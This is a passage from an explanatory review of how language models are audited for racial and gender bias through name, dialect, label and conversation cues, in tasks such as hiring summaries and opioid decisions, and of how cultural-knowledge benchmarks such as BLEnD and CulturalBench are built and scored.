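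To test whether these differences could affect hiring, two models scored each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10 under eight names, one for each combination of race and gender. The table gives the share of candidates whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points when Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
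| Only the final sentence of the summary | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When GPT-4o-mini read only the final sentence, no group did significantly better or worse on average, so an ordinary audit would not have detected a problem. But one candidate in seven had scores at least two points apart. The problem was much smaller when the model read the whole summary, as an employer normally would, except among the tenth of candidates whose final sentences varied most in agency. Of these, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the model read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

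Much of this instability has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a different name caused a large change in the final sentence, running the prompt again with the same name also caused one. The name seems mostly to affect summaries that were already unstable, which looks more like arbitrary treatment than racial bias, though it's just as bad for a candidate who loses an interview. Employers can check for this instability cheaply by running each summary twice under the same name and having a person review the ones that change a lot.

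### Pain scores and opioid decisions

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, so a model trained on medical text could have learned to do the same. Young and Matthews tested this most thoroughly in their second study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations (for example, some models ran both with and without reasoning). The models read six cases the researchers had prepared, and most configurations also read 50 written by a clinician for an earlier test called Q-Pain. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave a name. The models rated the patient's pain and made a decision about opioids. In the Q-Pain cases, they decided whether to offer one and at what dose.

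None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. There is good evidence that any differences in pain scores are tiny. The largest gap in the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and equivalence tests showed that all 238 differences were within about a quarter of a point of zero. The six differences that remained significant under the narrower correction all favored Black patients and appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race.

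The opioid result is weaker. The researchers could not show that the difference was smaller than ten percentage points in 9 of 238 comparisons for offering an opioid and in 16 for choosing the high dose. One reason is that the answers were yes or no and each version of a patient had three runs per case, so one changed answer moved that case's result by 33 points. Another is that nine of the 17 configurations that read the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for other patients to be offered one more often.

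Ten points is also a large margin. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid. A test with a ten-point margin could pass a model with a gap almost that large.

The findings don't extend to medicine in general. The cases were short and the models had to answer in a fixed format, which may hide bias that would appear in longer notes. Young and Matthews also review earlier audits that did find differences. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. In another, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. But such audits rarely measure the noise floor, so it is often unclear how many of the changes the description caused.

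Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Within any one configuration, this share differed between patients by at most 9.7 percentage points. The way a model was run also seemed to matter. Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed version on the researchers' own computer, although the two setups also differed in software and prompt format.

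Such differences between models could create racial disparities even if no model's recommendations vary with a patient's race. If hospitals with mostly Black patients used one model and hospitals with mostly White patients used another, the two groups could receive very different doses for the same pain, and a name audit of either model alone would not detect the disparity.

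## Is a name a sound measure of race?

A name is a good test of how a model treats people with that name, but a weaker test of how it responds to race. Names also suggest class, age, religion and origins, and some models rarely infer race from a first name. Researchers often reach a different conclusion when they signal race through dialect, a stated label or an earlier conversation instead of a name.

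### What else a name suggests

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various names. The first names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education, so Gaddis could compare names whose bearers were equally likely to have Black mothers but differed in class. For example, DaQuan and Jabari were both names for which about 92% of the children had Black mothers, but 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

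Respondents recognized the Black names whose bearers had the least educated mothers as Black 92% of the time, but recognized those whose bearers had the most educated mothers only 60% of the time. They recognized Black first names 75% of the time without a surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one.

The names that signal race most clearly tend to come from less educated families, so an audit that uses them may partly measure a reaction to class. Names like Jabari reduce that problem but signal race less clearly.

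Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured the class signal directly in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents thought people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. In three of the surveys, respondents had just answered a question about race, which could have brought class stereotypes to mind. But White names still ranked above Black and Hispanic names in a fourth survey that asked only about class.

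In the fifth survey, respondents also learned what degree the person had. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree, though the gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities. A résumé therefore probably weakens the class signal without removing it, while a prompt that gives only a bicycle seller's name doesn't weaken it. These surveys measured what people infer, and a model may not have learned exactly the same associations.

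Names can also carry other information. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that South Indian names often indicate caste, and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Immigrant parents may choose a name that preserves their origins or one that protects a child from discrimination, so a name can reflect a family's attitude to assimilation as well as its ancestry.

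Lists of American names have the same problem. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used include Jewish and Greek names as White names, and Mohammad, Mamadou and Fatou as Black names. A model may respond to the religion or West African origins that these three names suggest. It may also respond to the age that a name like Bessie suggests, or to how familiar a name is, as in the résumé-ranking test, where Black names gained the advantage once the White names were equally rare.

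Only a minority of Black Americans have distinctively Black names. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Many of the others had names such as Joshua or Ashley. A name audit can't show how a model would treat these people if something other than their name indicated their race.

This is also why software that guesses people's race from their names makes so many mistakes. Gautam and colleagues cite an evaluation in which such tools misidentified 55% to 75% of people who described themselves as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who described themselves as White, Chinese or Korean. The problem is less serious for an audit, because the tester isn't trying to identify real people and only needs a name that suggests the intended group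 to the person or system making the decision.

### Can changing a name count as changing race?

Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that any experiment can isolate the effect of race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if race caused the worse treatment. The usual way to test for a cause is to change it and keep everything else the same. But nobody can do that with an applicant's race, which has already influenced where the applicant grew up, went to school and found work.

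One response is to study something narrower than race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race consists of many elements and that researchers can study the effects of some of them separately. On this view, a name audit measures the effect of exposure to one racial cue.

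Researchers often draw a social category as one part of a causal diagram and assume modularity, meaning that they could change any part while the others continued to work as before. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the deeper objection that this assumption fails for social categories, because many supposed effects of a category are really part of what the category is.

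Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is sex, but they first explain the idea through an analogy with religion. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not separate effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics stopped going to Mass and attended Saturday services at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. An experimenter could tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who never goes to Mass and record the decision, but this wouldn't isolate the effect of Catholicism from the effect of its practices. They think the same mistake affects most interpretations of audit studies.

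Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an audit doesn't need to change anyone's race. It changes a signal that normally tracks race:

$$C \rightarrow S \rightarrow Y$$

Here $C$ is the category (race), $S$ is the signal (the name) and $Y$ is the outcome (a callback). The tester keeps $C$ fixed and changes $S$ from a name the applicant might have if Black to one the applicant might have if White. Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change the label and see what buyers offer. This test works even though the value of authenticity depends on social convention.

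This reply seems right for an applicant who wants to know whether the same application would have succeeded under another name. Employers and their software encounter race only through signals such as names, so an audit can detect unequal treatment without first settling what race is.

But the reply leaves open which associations a tester should remove. Suppose a model rejects Jamal because it associates the name with poverty. Crabtree and colleagues describe two reasonable views. One is that the association between being Black and being poor is part of how racial discrimination works, so removing it would hide some of the discrimination. The other is that the association is a flaw in the experiment if the tester wants to measure the effect of race apart from class. Two auditors could therefore agree on the size of a gap but disagree about how much of it to call racial. Testers could vary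 race and class separately, for example by giving Black and White names to both richer and poorer applicants, and report both effects.

Weinberger's argument also requires that the signal work. If buyers can't read the label on the painting, the price won't change, however much they care about authenticity.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They used 14,440 requests for advice: 4,440 about whether to see a doctor, 5,000 about what salary to ask for and 5,000 about whether something was legal. They chose questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They then signaled the user's group in four ways:

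- **Name.** A line of stored memory gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the request into AAVE, so that "I have had tremors" became "I been having tremors". A native speaker checked all 546 separately translated pieces of text and corrected two.
- **Dialogue history.** The request followed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American.
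- **Explicit label.** The stored memory described the user, for example as a Black male.

Dialect signaled only race, while the other three cues could also signal gender. The researchers combined these cues with different name lists and conversation datasets to produce 14.8 million prompts, which they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each request $i$, they measured how far a cue $c$ moved the average answer from the answer without any cue:

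$$d_c(i) = \bar{y}_c(i) - \bar{y}_0(i)$$

They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern of effects across requests, and 0 would mean that the patterns had no linear relationship.

| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Dialogue histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
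| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Dialogue history and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| AAVE and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The type of cue mattered more than the group it signaled. The correlation between Black and White users averaged 0.98 when both groups were signaled by the same type of cue, but it was 0.66 for the same group under different types of cue.

These correlations don't show which group got better answers, so the researchers also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine.

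Two cues can meet this standard even if one shows almost no gap. In Llama's legal advice, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, so the supposed reversal was between a 5% disadvantage for Black users and practically equal treatment. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the lowest ratio was 0.999. OLMo2's legal advice is a better example of a real reversal, with ratios from 0.984 to 1.063.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked how often an auditor using only one cue would reach a different verdict from the majority of cues. For race, this happened in 23 of 71 cases (32.4%). The verdict could be an advantage for Black users, an advantage for White users, or parity, so the 32.4% includes cases where one cue showed a gap and most showed none. It doesn't mean that a third of audits would name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

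Results from names rarely differed from the majority result, but this is weak evidence that names are the most reliable cue. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names with almost identical effects, so names had a large influence on the majority result. Results from dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, and results from dialogue history in five.

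### More models and tasks

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, ran a similar test on seven models and collected about 10.5 million responses. They signaled age, gender or race with six cues. Four were a name or an explicit label, placed in either the system prompt (the background instructions a developer gives a model) or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, one written by real users and one by a language model playing a user.

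The tasks included medical and legal advice, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, and writing about political issues. With eight tasks and three demographic attributes, there were 24 comparisons for each cue:

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation by a real user | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit label in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

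An auditor would have found almost no bias with names in the system prompt, but would have found it nearly everywhere if users stated their group. Weeber and colleagues think a model may treat a stated label as a request for a tailored answer. Few users mention their race when asking about a headache, so an audit with labels may overstate the bias most people encounter.

The direction of the difference could also change with the cue. In the dispute task, when the cue was an earlier conversation, models tended to agree with the Reddit verdict more often for Black users than for White users. The pattern reversed when the prompt stated the user's race.

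The correlations between cues were between 0.91 and 0.96, much higher than in the other study. But Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues compared only how far each cue moved the answers. Two cues can easily produce similar answers overall and still give different estimates of a small gap between groups.

The counts of significant differences also need some caution. Weeber and colleagues used only five names or five conversations for each group, and their test treated each response as a separate observation, so a few unusual conversations could create a significant difference that has little to do with the group. Using Greg to represent all White men has the same problem. This problem makes the count of 9 out of 24 for real conversations less certain, but it can't easily explain why names in the system prompt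 produced so few differences.

### Does the model infer race from the name?

One explanation for the disagreements is that some cues barely signal race to a model. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
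|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names from voter files | 11.2% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Names from mortgage applications | 4.7% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Names from survey ratings | 4.7% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Dialogue history (two datasets) | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Human respondents in Gaddis's survey identified Black first names correctly 75% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so 8.6% of the time with names from the survey list, which includes Jamal, Lakisha and Tyrone.

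The instructions probably explain part of this difference. They told the models to choose Black or White, whichever was more plausible given language patterns in the US population, which may have encouraged them to answer "White" when unsure. The models also had only a first name and a question about a topic such as weight loss. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, models identified the Black profiles almost every time, but those profiles also included a line about affiliations. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide to these prompts, not a general measure of what models know about names.

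Even so, they change how one should read an audit that finds no gap. Suppose that a model treats users differently only when it infers their race, and that the difference is then $\delta$. If it infers "Black" from a share $q$ of Black names and a share $r$ of White names, the audit will measure

$$\text{gap} = (q - r)\,\delta$$

With $q = 8.6\%$ and $r = 0$, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as a gap of less than 0.9 points. To detect it, an audit would need about 135 times as many pairs as one in which every name worked, because the required number of pairs grows with the square of $1/q$. A small audit would almost certainly report no significant difference, yet the same model might treat a user quite differently if a photograph or a passing remark revealed the user's race.

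Something similar may have happened in experiments with human employers. Gaddis describes three audits that studied similar questions in many of the same cities at about the same time. In one of them, the Black applicants had ordinary first names and typically Black surnames, and the researchers found no racial discrimination. Employers may not have noticed that the surnames signaled race, though the studies differed in other ways too.

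Finding no difference is still good news for the people whose names were in the audit, since the model treated them equally on that task. But it's weak evidence that the model ignores race unless the tester also shows that the model recognized race from those names. The tester can check this with little effort by asking the same model to guess the group in a separate session, then repeating part of the audit with a stronger cue.

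### When the wording matters more than the group

A cue can also change the answer without the model inferring race. OLMo2 never classified an AAVE prompt as coming from a Black user, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of the three models. It recommended salaries about 8% lower for AAVE prompts than for standard English ones. In the other two tasks, it answered "yes" 4% to 8% more often.

Tonneau and colleagues compared how difficult the prompts were to read, using a formula based on the length of words and sentences. Without a cue, the average prompt was at about an American sixth-grade level. AAVE lowered this by 0.7 of a grade, while dialogue history raised it by 4.5 to 5.1 grades and made the prompts four to seven times as long. A cue that changes this much of the text could affect the answer for many reasons besides race.

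The researchers then tried to separate these influences statistically. The race a model guessed predicted its answers better than the race the cue was supposed to signal. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, whereas a Black cue added only about $240. But this evidence is fragile, because the model's guess remained a significant predictor in only four of the nine combinations of task and model when the researchers also accounted for features such as length, sentiment and politeness.

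The choice of task seems to matter most when the cue is dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models judged speakers of AAVE more harshly than speakers of standard English, for instance by matching them with less prestigious jobs. The same models expressed much more favorable views when asked about Black people directly. Törnberg later tested 19 models and also found a large dialect penalty, including in judgements of whether a person was hireable. The effects on advice are smaller and less consistent. Tonneau and colleagues found that AAVE raised or lowered the outcome depending on the model and the task.

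There is good evidence that models penalize AAVE when they judge the speaker, but much less evidence that they consistently give AAVE speakers worse advice. As in Törnberg's test, it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to AAVE, because Tonneau and colleagues compared it only with standard English. They point out that a comparison dialect associated with White speakers would have its own associations with region or class.

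Earlier conversations pose a different problem, because people talk to chatbots about different things. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics after more than 34,000 real conversations and tested three models. The differences between demographic groups were small, even where they were statistically significant. For salaries, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, but the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between two individual conversations.

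The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Users who had been discussing luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and users who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. The researchers compared pairs of users to see how much topic and group each mattered. These are the average differences in the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended:

| | Same demographic group | Different demographic groups |
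|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Being in different groups added at most $14 to the difference between users, while discussing different topics added roughly $180. Users who discussed the same broad topic still differed by about $1,500, so most of the variation came from something else.

The models probably weren't working out who the users were. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess users' ethnicity from their conversations, it scored 68.4 out of 100, lower than the 73.2 it would have scored by always guessing the largest group.

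Topics can still create differences between groups, because groups discuss different things. Younger users, for example, talked more about looking for work, which may help explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues included topic in their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic characteristics fell by only about 14%.

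## How is a model's knowledge of cultures tested, and what do the tests show?

A culture test needs an answer key, unlike a name audit, where the tester only compares a model's outputs with each other. For example, a tester has to ask Indonesians which holiday brings their families together before testing whether a model can name it.

Tests built this way have found that models know far more about everyday life in the United States or Spain than in Ethiopia or Northern Nigeria. Scores also depend heavily on the format. In a 2026 competition, GPT-4.1 was right 93% of the time when it chose from four options, but only about 60% of the time when it had to supply the answer itself. A related kind of test, which compares a model's opinions with national surveys, is much less reliable.

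### From residents' answers to a score

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains about 52,600 question-answer pairs on 16 countries or regions, in 13 languages. The researchers asked natives of each place to write questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and to avoid stereotypes. They removed questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 they could ask everywhere, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack.

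Five residents then answered each question in their own language, without using a search engine or a chatbot. Each could give up to three short answers. Local reviewers merged answers that meant the same thing and counted the votes. Residents often disagreed, and the most common answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

For the question about family holidays in Indonesia, four of the five residents named Eid al-Fitr, three named Christmas and two named New Year. A tester could turn those votes into a mark in several ways:

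| Model's answer | Any resident's answer counts | Only the most common answer counts | Share of residents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eid al-Fitr | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Christmas | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| New Year | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Thanksgiving | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Myung and colleagues accepted any resident's answer for the short-answer questions. A model's score for a country is then

$$S = \frac{100}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_q$$

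where $Q$ is the set of questions and $s_q$ is 1 if the model's reply contains at least one accepted answer and 0 if it doesn't. They gave each question to the model twice, once directly and once with an instruction to answer as a local person, and averaged the two scores. They left out questions that three or more residents couldn't answer, such as the one about Ethiopia's most popular indoor sport.

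This rule is fair to Indonesia's Christians, but it is lenient. An odd answer from one resident counts as much as one that every resident gave, and a model that lists five holidays when told to give one answer has five chances to be right. The rule also accepts more answers for some places than for others, with an average of 4.38 per question for the United States and 2.55 for Ethiopia. That difference probably explains little of the gap in models' scores between the two countries, though, because models do badly on Assam, in India, which has the most accepted answers per question (4.65), and well on South Korea, which has 2.83.

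In the multiple-choice questions, the correct option is the most common answer, and the wrong options are mostly popular answers from other countries. The options for the Indonesian question might be Eid al-Fitr, Thanksgiving, Chuseok (a Korean harvest festival) and Novruz (the spring new year in Azerbaijan). A model could answer correctly using only the fact that most Indonesians are Muslim.

### Judging every option separately

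*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) excludes questions with disputed answers. People wrote questions from their own experience, for instance about Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues, and revised them to make them harder for a model. Five people who had grown up in the region then ticked every option they thought correct, and the researchers kept a question only if at least four of them agreed on an answer. This reduced more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions. The filter makes the answer key more dependable but leaves out customs on which residents are divided.

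In the benchmark's easy version, the model chooses from four options, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 89.6% right. In the hard version, the model judges each option true or false in a separate prompt and has to get all four right. On this version o1 scored 61.4%, compared with 92.4% for people. By this rule, Christmas, with three votes out of five, would be false for Indonesia, and a model that accepted it would get the whole question wrong, although the same answer earns full marks in BLEnD.

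Chiu and colleagues suspect that models can do well on the easy version by guessing. They showed that a program could get 40% right by picking the option most closely associated with the country's name, without seeing the question. Random guessing would get 25%. But some of the drop between the versions occurs because the hard version requires a model to judge all four options correctly. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right $0.885^4 \approx 61\%$ of the time.

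The clearest weakness was on questions with several right answers. Models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with more than one, while people's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. For example, people in China use both chopsticks and spoons, but a model may accept only chopsticks. Such a model could do well on most culture tests and still give users an oversimplified picture of a culture.

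### What models know about different places

In BLEnD's original results, the models averaged 79% on questions about the United States, 69% on Spain, 51% on Iran, 21% on Northern Nigeria and 12% on Ethiopia, all asked in the local language. Reviewers judged 48% of the GPT-4 errors they examined for Ethiopia to be stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered food questions with seblak, a famous local dish, whatever the question was. For North Korea, it often described South Korea instead.

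Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place and ran a competition on it, with 62 teams submitting final results. They also tested GPT-4.1 with simple instructions. These are some of its scores on the new questions, in percent:

| Place (local language) | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice, English |
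|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

GPT-4.1 answered almost all the multiple-choice questions about daily life in Bulgaria correctly, but it did worse when it had to write short answers. The short-answer scores probably understate what it knows, because the scoring program looks for matching words and can miss a correct answer in a different form. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers about Iran, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the program had.

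The top-ranked team's short-answer system looked up regional facts and used the newer GPT-5.2, but its average score of 59.5% only matched that of plain GPT-4.1. On the older questions, some systems had perfect scores for China and near-perfect ones for Ethiopia. Ousidhoum and colleagues limited their main results to the new places because they think developers may have trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the older questions, which have been public since 2024. None of these scores comes from the models released in the autumn of 2026, which may do better.

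Models also have gaps in everyday knowledge about places close to their developers. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on quiz questions, 3,300 of them in six European languages and 5,340 only in French. The models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant.

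The study also shows that the choice of questions can distort a regional comparison. On average, models did better on questions about Africa than on those about Europe. Mosolova and Seddah explain that the African questions included famous subjects such as ancient Egypt, while the European ones covered subjects such as French cheeses and forgotten comedians. BLEnD avoids much of this problem by using the same 500 questions for every region.

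### Why the local language helps in some places and not in others

People write about their daily lives mostly in their own language, so a question in Spanish may draw on things a model learned only from Spanish text. But the model also has to process the question and phrase an answer in that language, and it was trained on far less Amharic than Spanish. Whether the local language helps depends on which of these effects is larger. The table shows BLEnD's short-answer scores for two models from 2023 and 2024, in percent.

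| Place (language) | GPT-4, local | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local | Claude 3 Opus, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 61.3 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81.0 | 69.7 | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| North Korea (Korean) | 49.3 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 42.0 |
| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 49.1 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.9 | 37.7 | 46.4 | 35.0 |
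| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.9 | 46.0 | 35.4 | 40.8 |

Myung and colleagues found that, averaged over all the models they tested, English worked better for cultures whose languages have little text available. The two models in the table show that this varies by model. GPT-4 did worse in Azerbaijani and Assamese than in English, but Claude 3 Opus did better in those two languages than in English. Of the 14 places with a local language other than English, Opus did better in the local language for all but Ethiopia. Even GPT-4 did better in Hausa than in English. As models get better at a language, asking in it should help more often.

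A model's skill in a language can't fully explain its scores, because it can score very differently on places that share the language. GPT-4 scored 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, both in Korean. In the 2026 competition, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Singapore and 38.6% on Sri Lanka, both in Tamil. Most people in Ireland live their daily lives in English, so a model would learn about them from English text, and GPT-4.1 scored 19 points higher on Ireland in English than in Irish.

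The test language may also explain why two studies disagree about whether local developers make better models for their own region. In BLEnD, Myung and colleagues found that they often do. In CulturalBench, which is only in English, Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on East Asia. On BLEnD's questions about China, the best Qwen model narrowly beat GPT-4 in Chinese (79.1% to 77.3%) and narrowly lost to it in English (69.3% to 70.9%).

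However, small score differences between languages mean little. The scoring program uses different software for each language and compares English replies with translations of what residents wrote. It can miss correct answers worth 18 points in Persian, so it could easily create a five-point gap between two languages.

### Comparing a model's values with a country's

Other researchers compare a model's answers with opinion surveys instead of an answer key. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) provided a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, which both poll people in many countries. A tester might ask the model to rate how important something is, from "very important" to "not at all important". The tester then converts the answers to numbers and checks which countries' averages are closest to the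 model's.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys. All five models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the more recent models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases.

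*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from what people in those countries had said. If a test measures only the distance between a model's answers and people's answers, a model that always answers near the middle will seem to share the values of whichever countries happen to be there. The study therefore also considers how far a model's answers for a country differ from its own average for all countries.

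Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the more basic objection that the results depend on how the tester presents the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

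That is less surprising given how little countries differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. With four options, neighboring answers are 0.333 apart, so countries typically differ by about a third of a step. If reversing the options shifts a model's answers one step in the same direction on a third of the questions, its answers have shifted by about as much as one country's differ from another's.

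Khan and colleagues also found that a model's resemblance to a culture on some values didn't predict its resemblance on others, and that even carefully optimized instructions to answer from a culture's perspective produced erratic answers. In one case study, they revisited an earlier experiment in which a model had to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The main findings no longer held when the answer options included indifference. As with the "don't know" option in bias tests, the apparent preference depended partly on which answers were available.

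People are sensitive to the order of options too, and pollsters handle this by rotating the options and averaging the answers. Testers could do the same with models, and the stereotype audits described earlier gave much steadier results when they spread their questions over many prompts. But as in those audits, a neutral average can hide two strong and opposite answers, so averaging can't show that a model has stable values to measure. Tao and colleagues' result is therefore reasonable evidence of a Western lean in OpenAI's models, but a claim that some model is closer to Sweden than to the Netherlands would need much stronger evidence.

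### Is a country a culture?

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) that most culture tests start from the wrong idea of culture. They reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures, though many of those papers acknowledged that nations aren't culturally uniform. Only 12% of the 57 mentioned that culture changes while a benchmark stays the same.

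Their deeper criticism is that people create a culture as they deal with each other, so it isn't a list of facts about a group. The same person can act as a Catholic, a nurse and a Glaswegian in one day. In the American Midwest, for example, many people call a fizzy drink "pop". But people also know that Midwesterners are supposed to say "pop", so they can use the word to sound Midwestern or avoid it if they don't want to. Text about Midwesterners records this reputation as much as how they speak. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a program that collects statements such as "people in this group do that" from the web can only learn stereotypes.

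BLEnD is less exposed to this criticism because its answers come from residents. But residents who say what people in their country usually eat are describing a typical compatriot, and they may have stereotypes of their own. The answers also depend on which residents were asked. The same five men answered all the questions about Ethiopia, and all five respondents for Assam were women. A habit or blind spot shared by all five people would affect the whole answer key for that place, and asking more questions wouldn't correct it.

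Some of the tests' data show how much culture can vary within one country. In Northern Nigeria, four residents named Eid as the family holiday and three named Christmas. Chiu and colleagues found that questions about Welsh customs had failed their agreement rule because people elsewhere in Britain didn't know the answers, so they asked people in Wales instead. Ousidhoum and colleagues tested models on Singapore in four languages, and GPT-4.1's short-answer score ranged from 65.2% in Tamil to 85.2% in English. A single score for Singapore would hide that difference, though some of it is due to language.

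A tester can check whether a group shares one set of answers before treating it as one culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies cultural consensus theory to language models. This method from anthropology measures how strongly people agree across many questions. If one shared set of answers fits the pattern of agreement, the method estimates those answers and gives more weight to people who seem to know them well. If two sets fit better, the group probably contains at least two cultures. Five people per country are too few to do this well, so adding residents to future tests would be more urgent than adding questions.

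### What a culture test can establish

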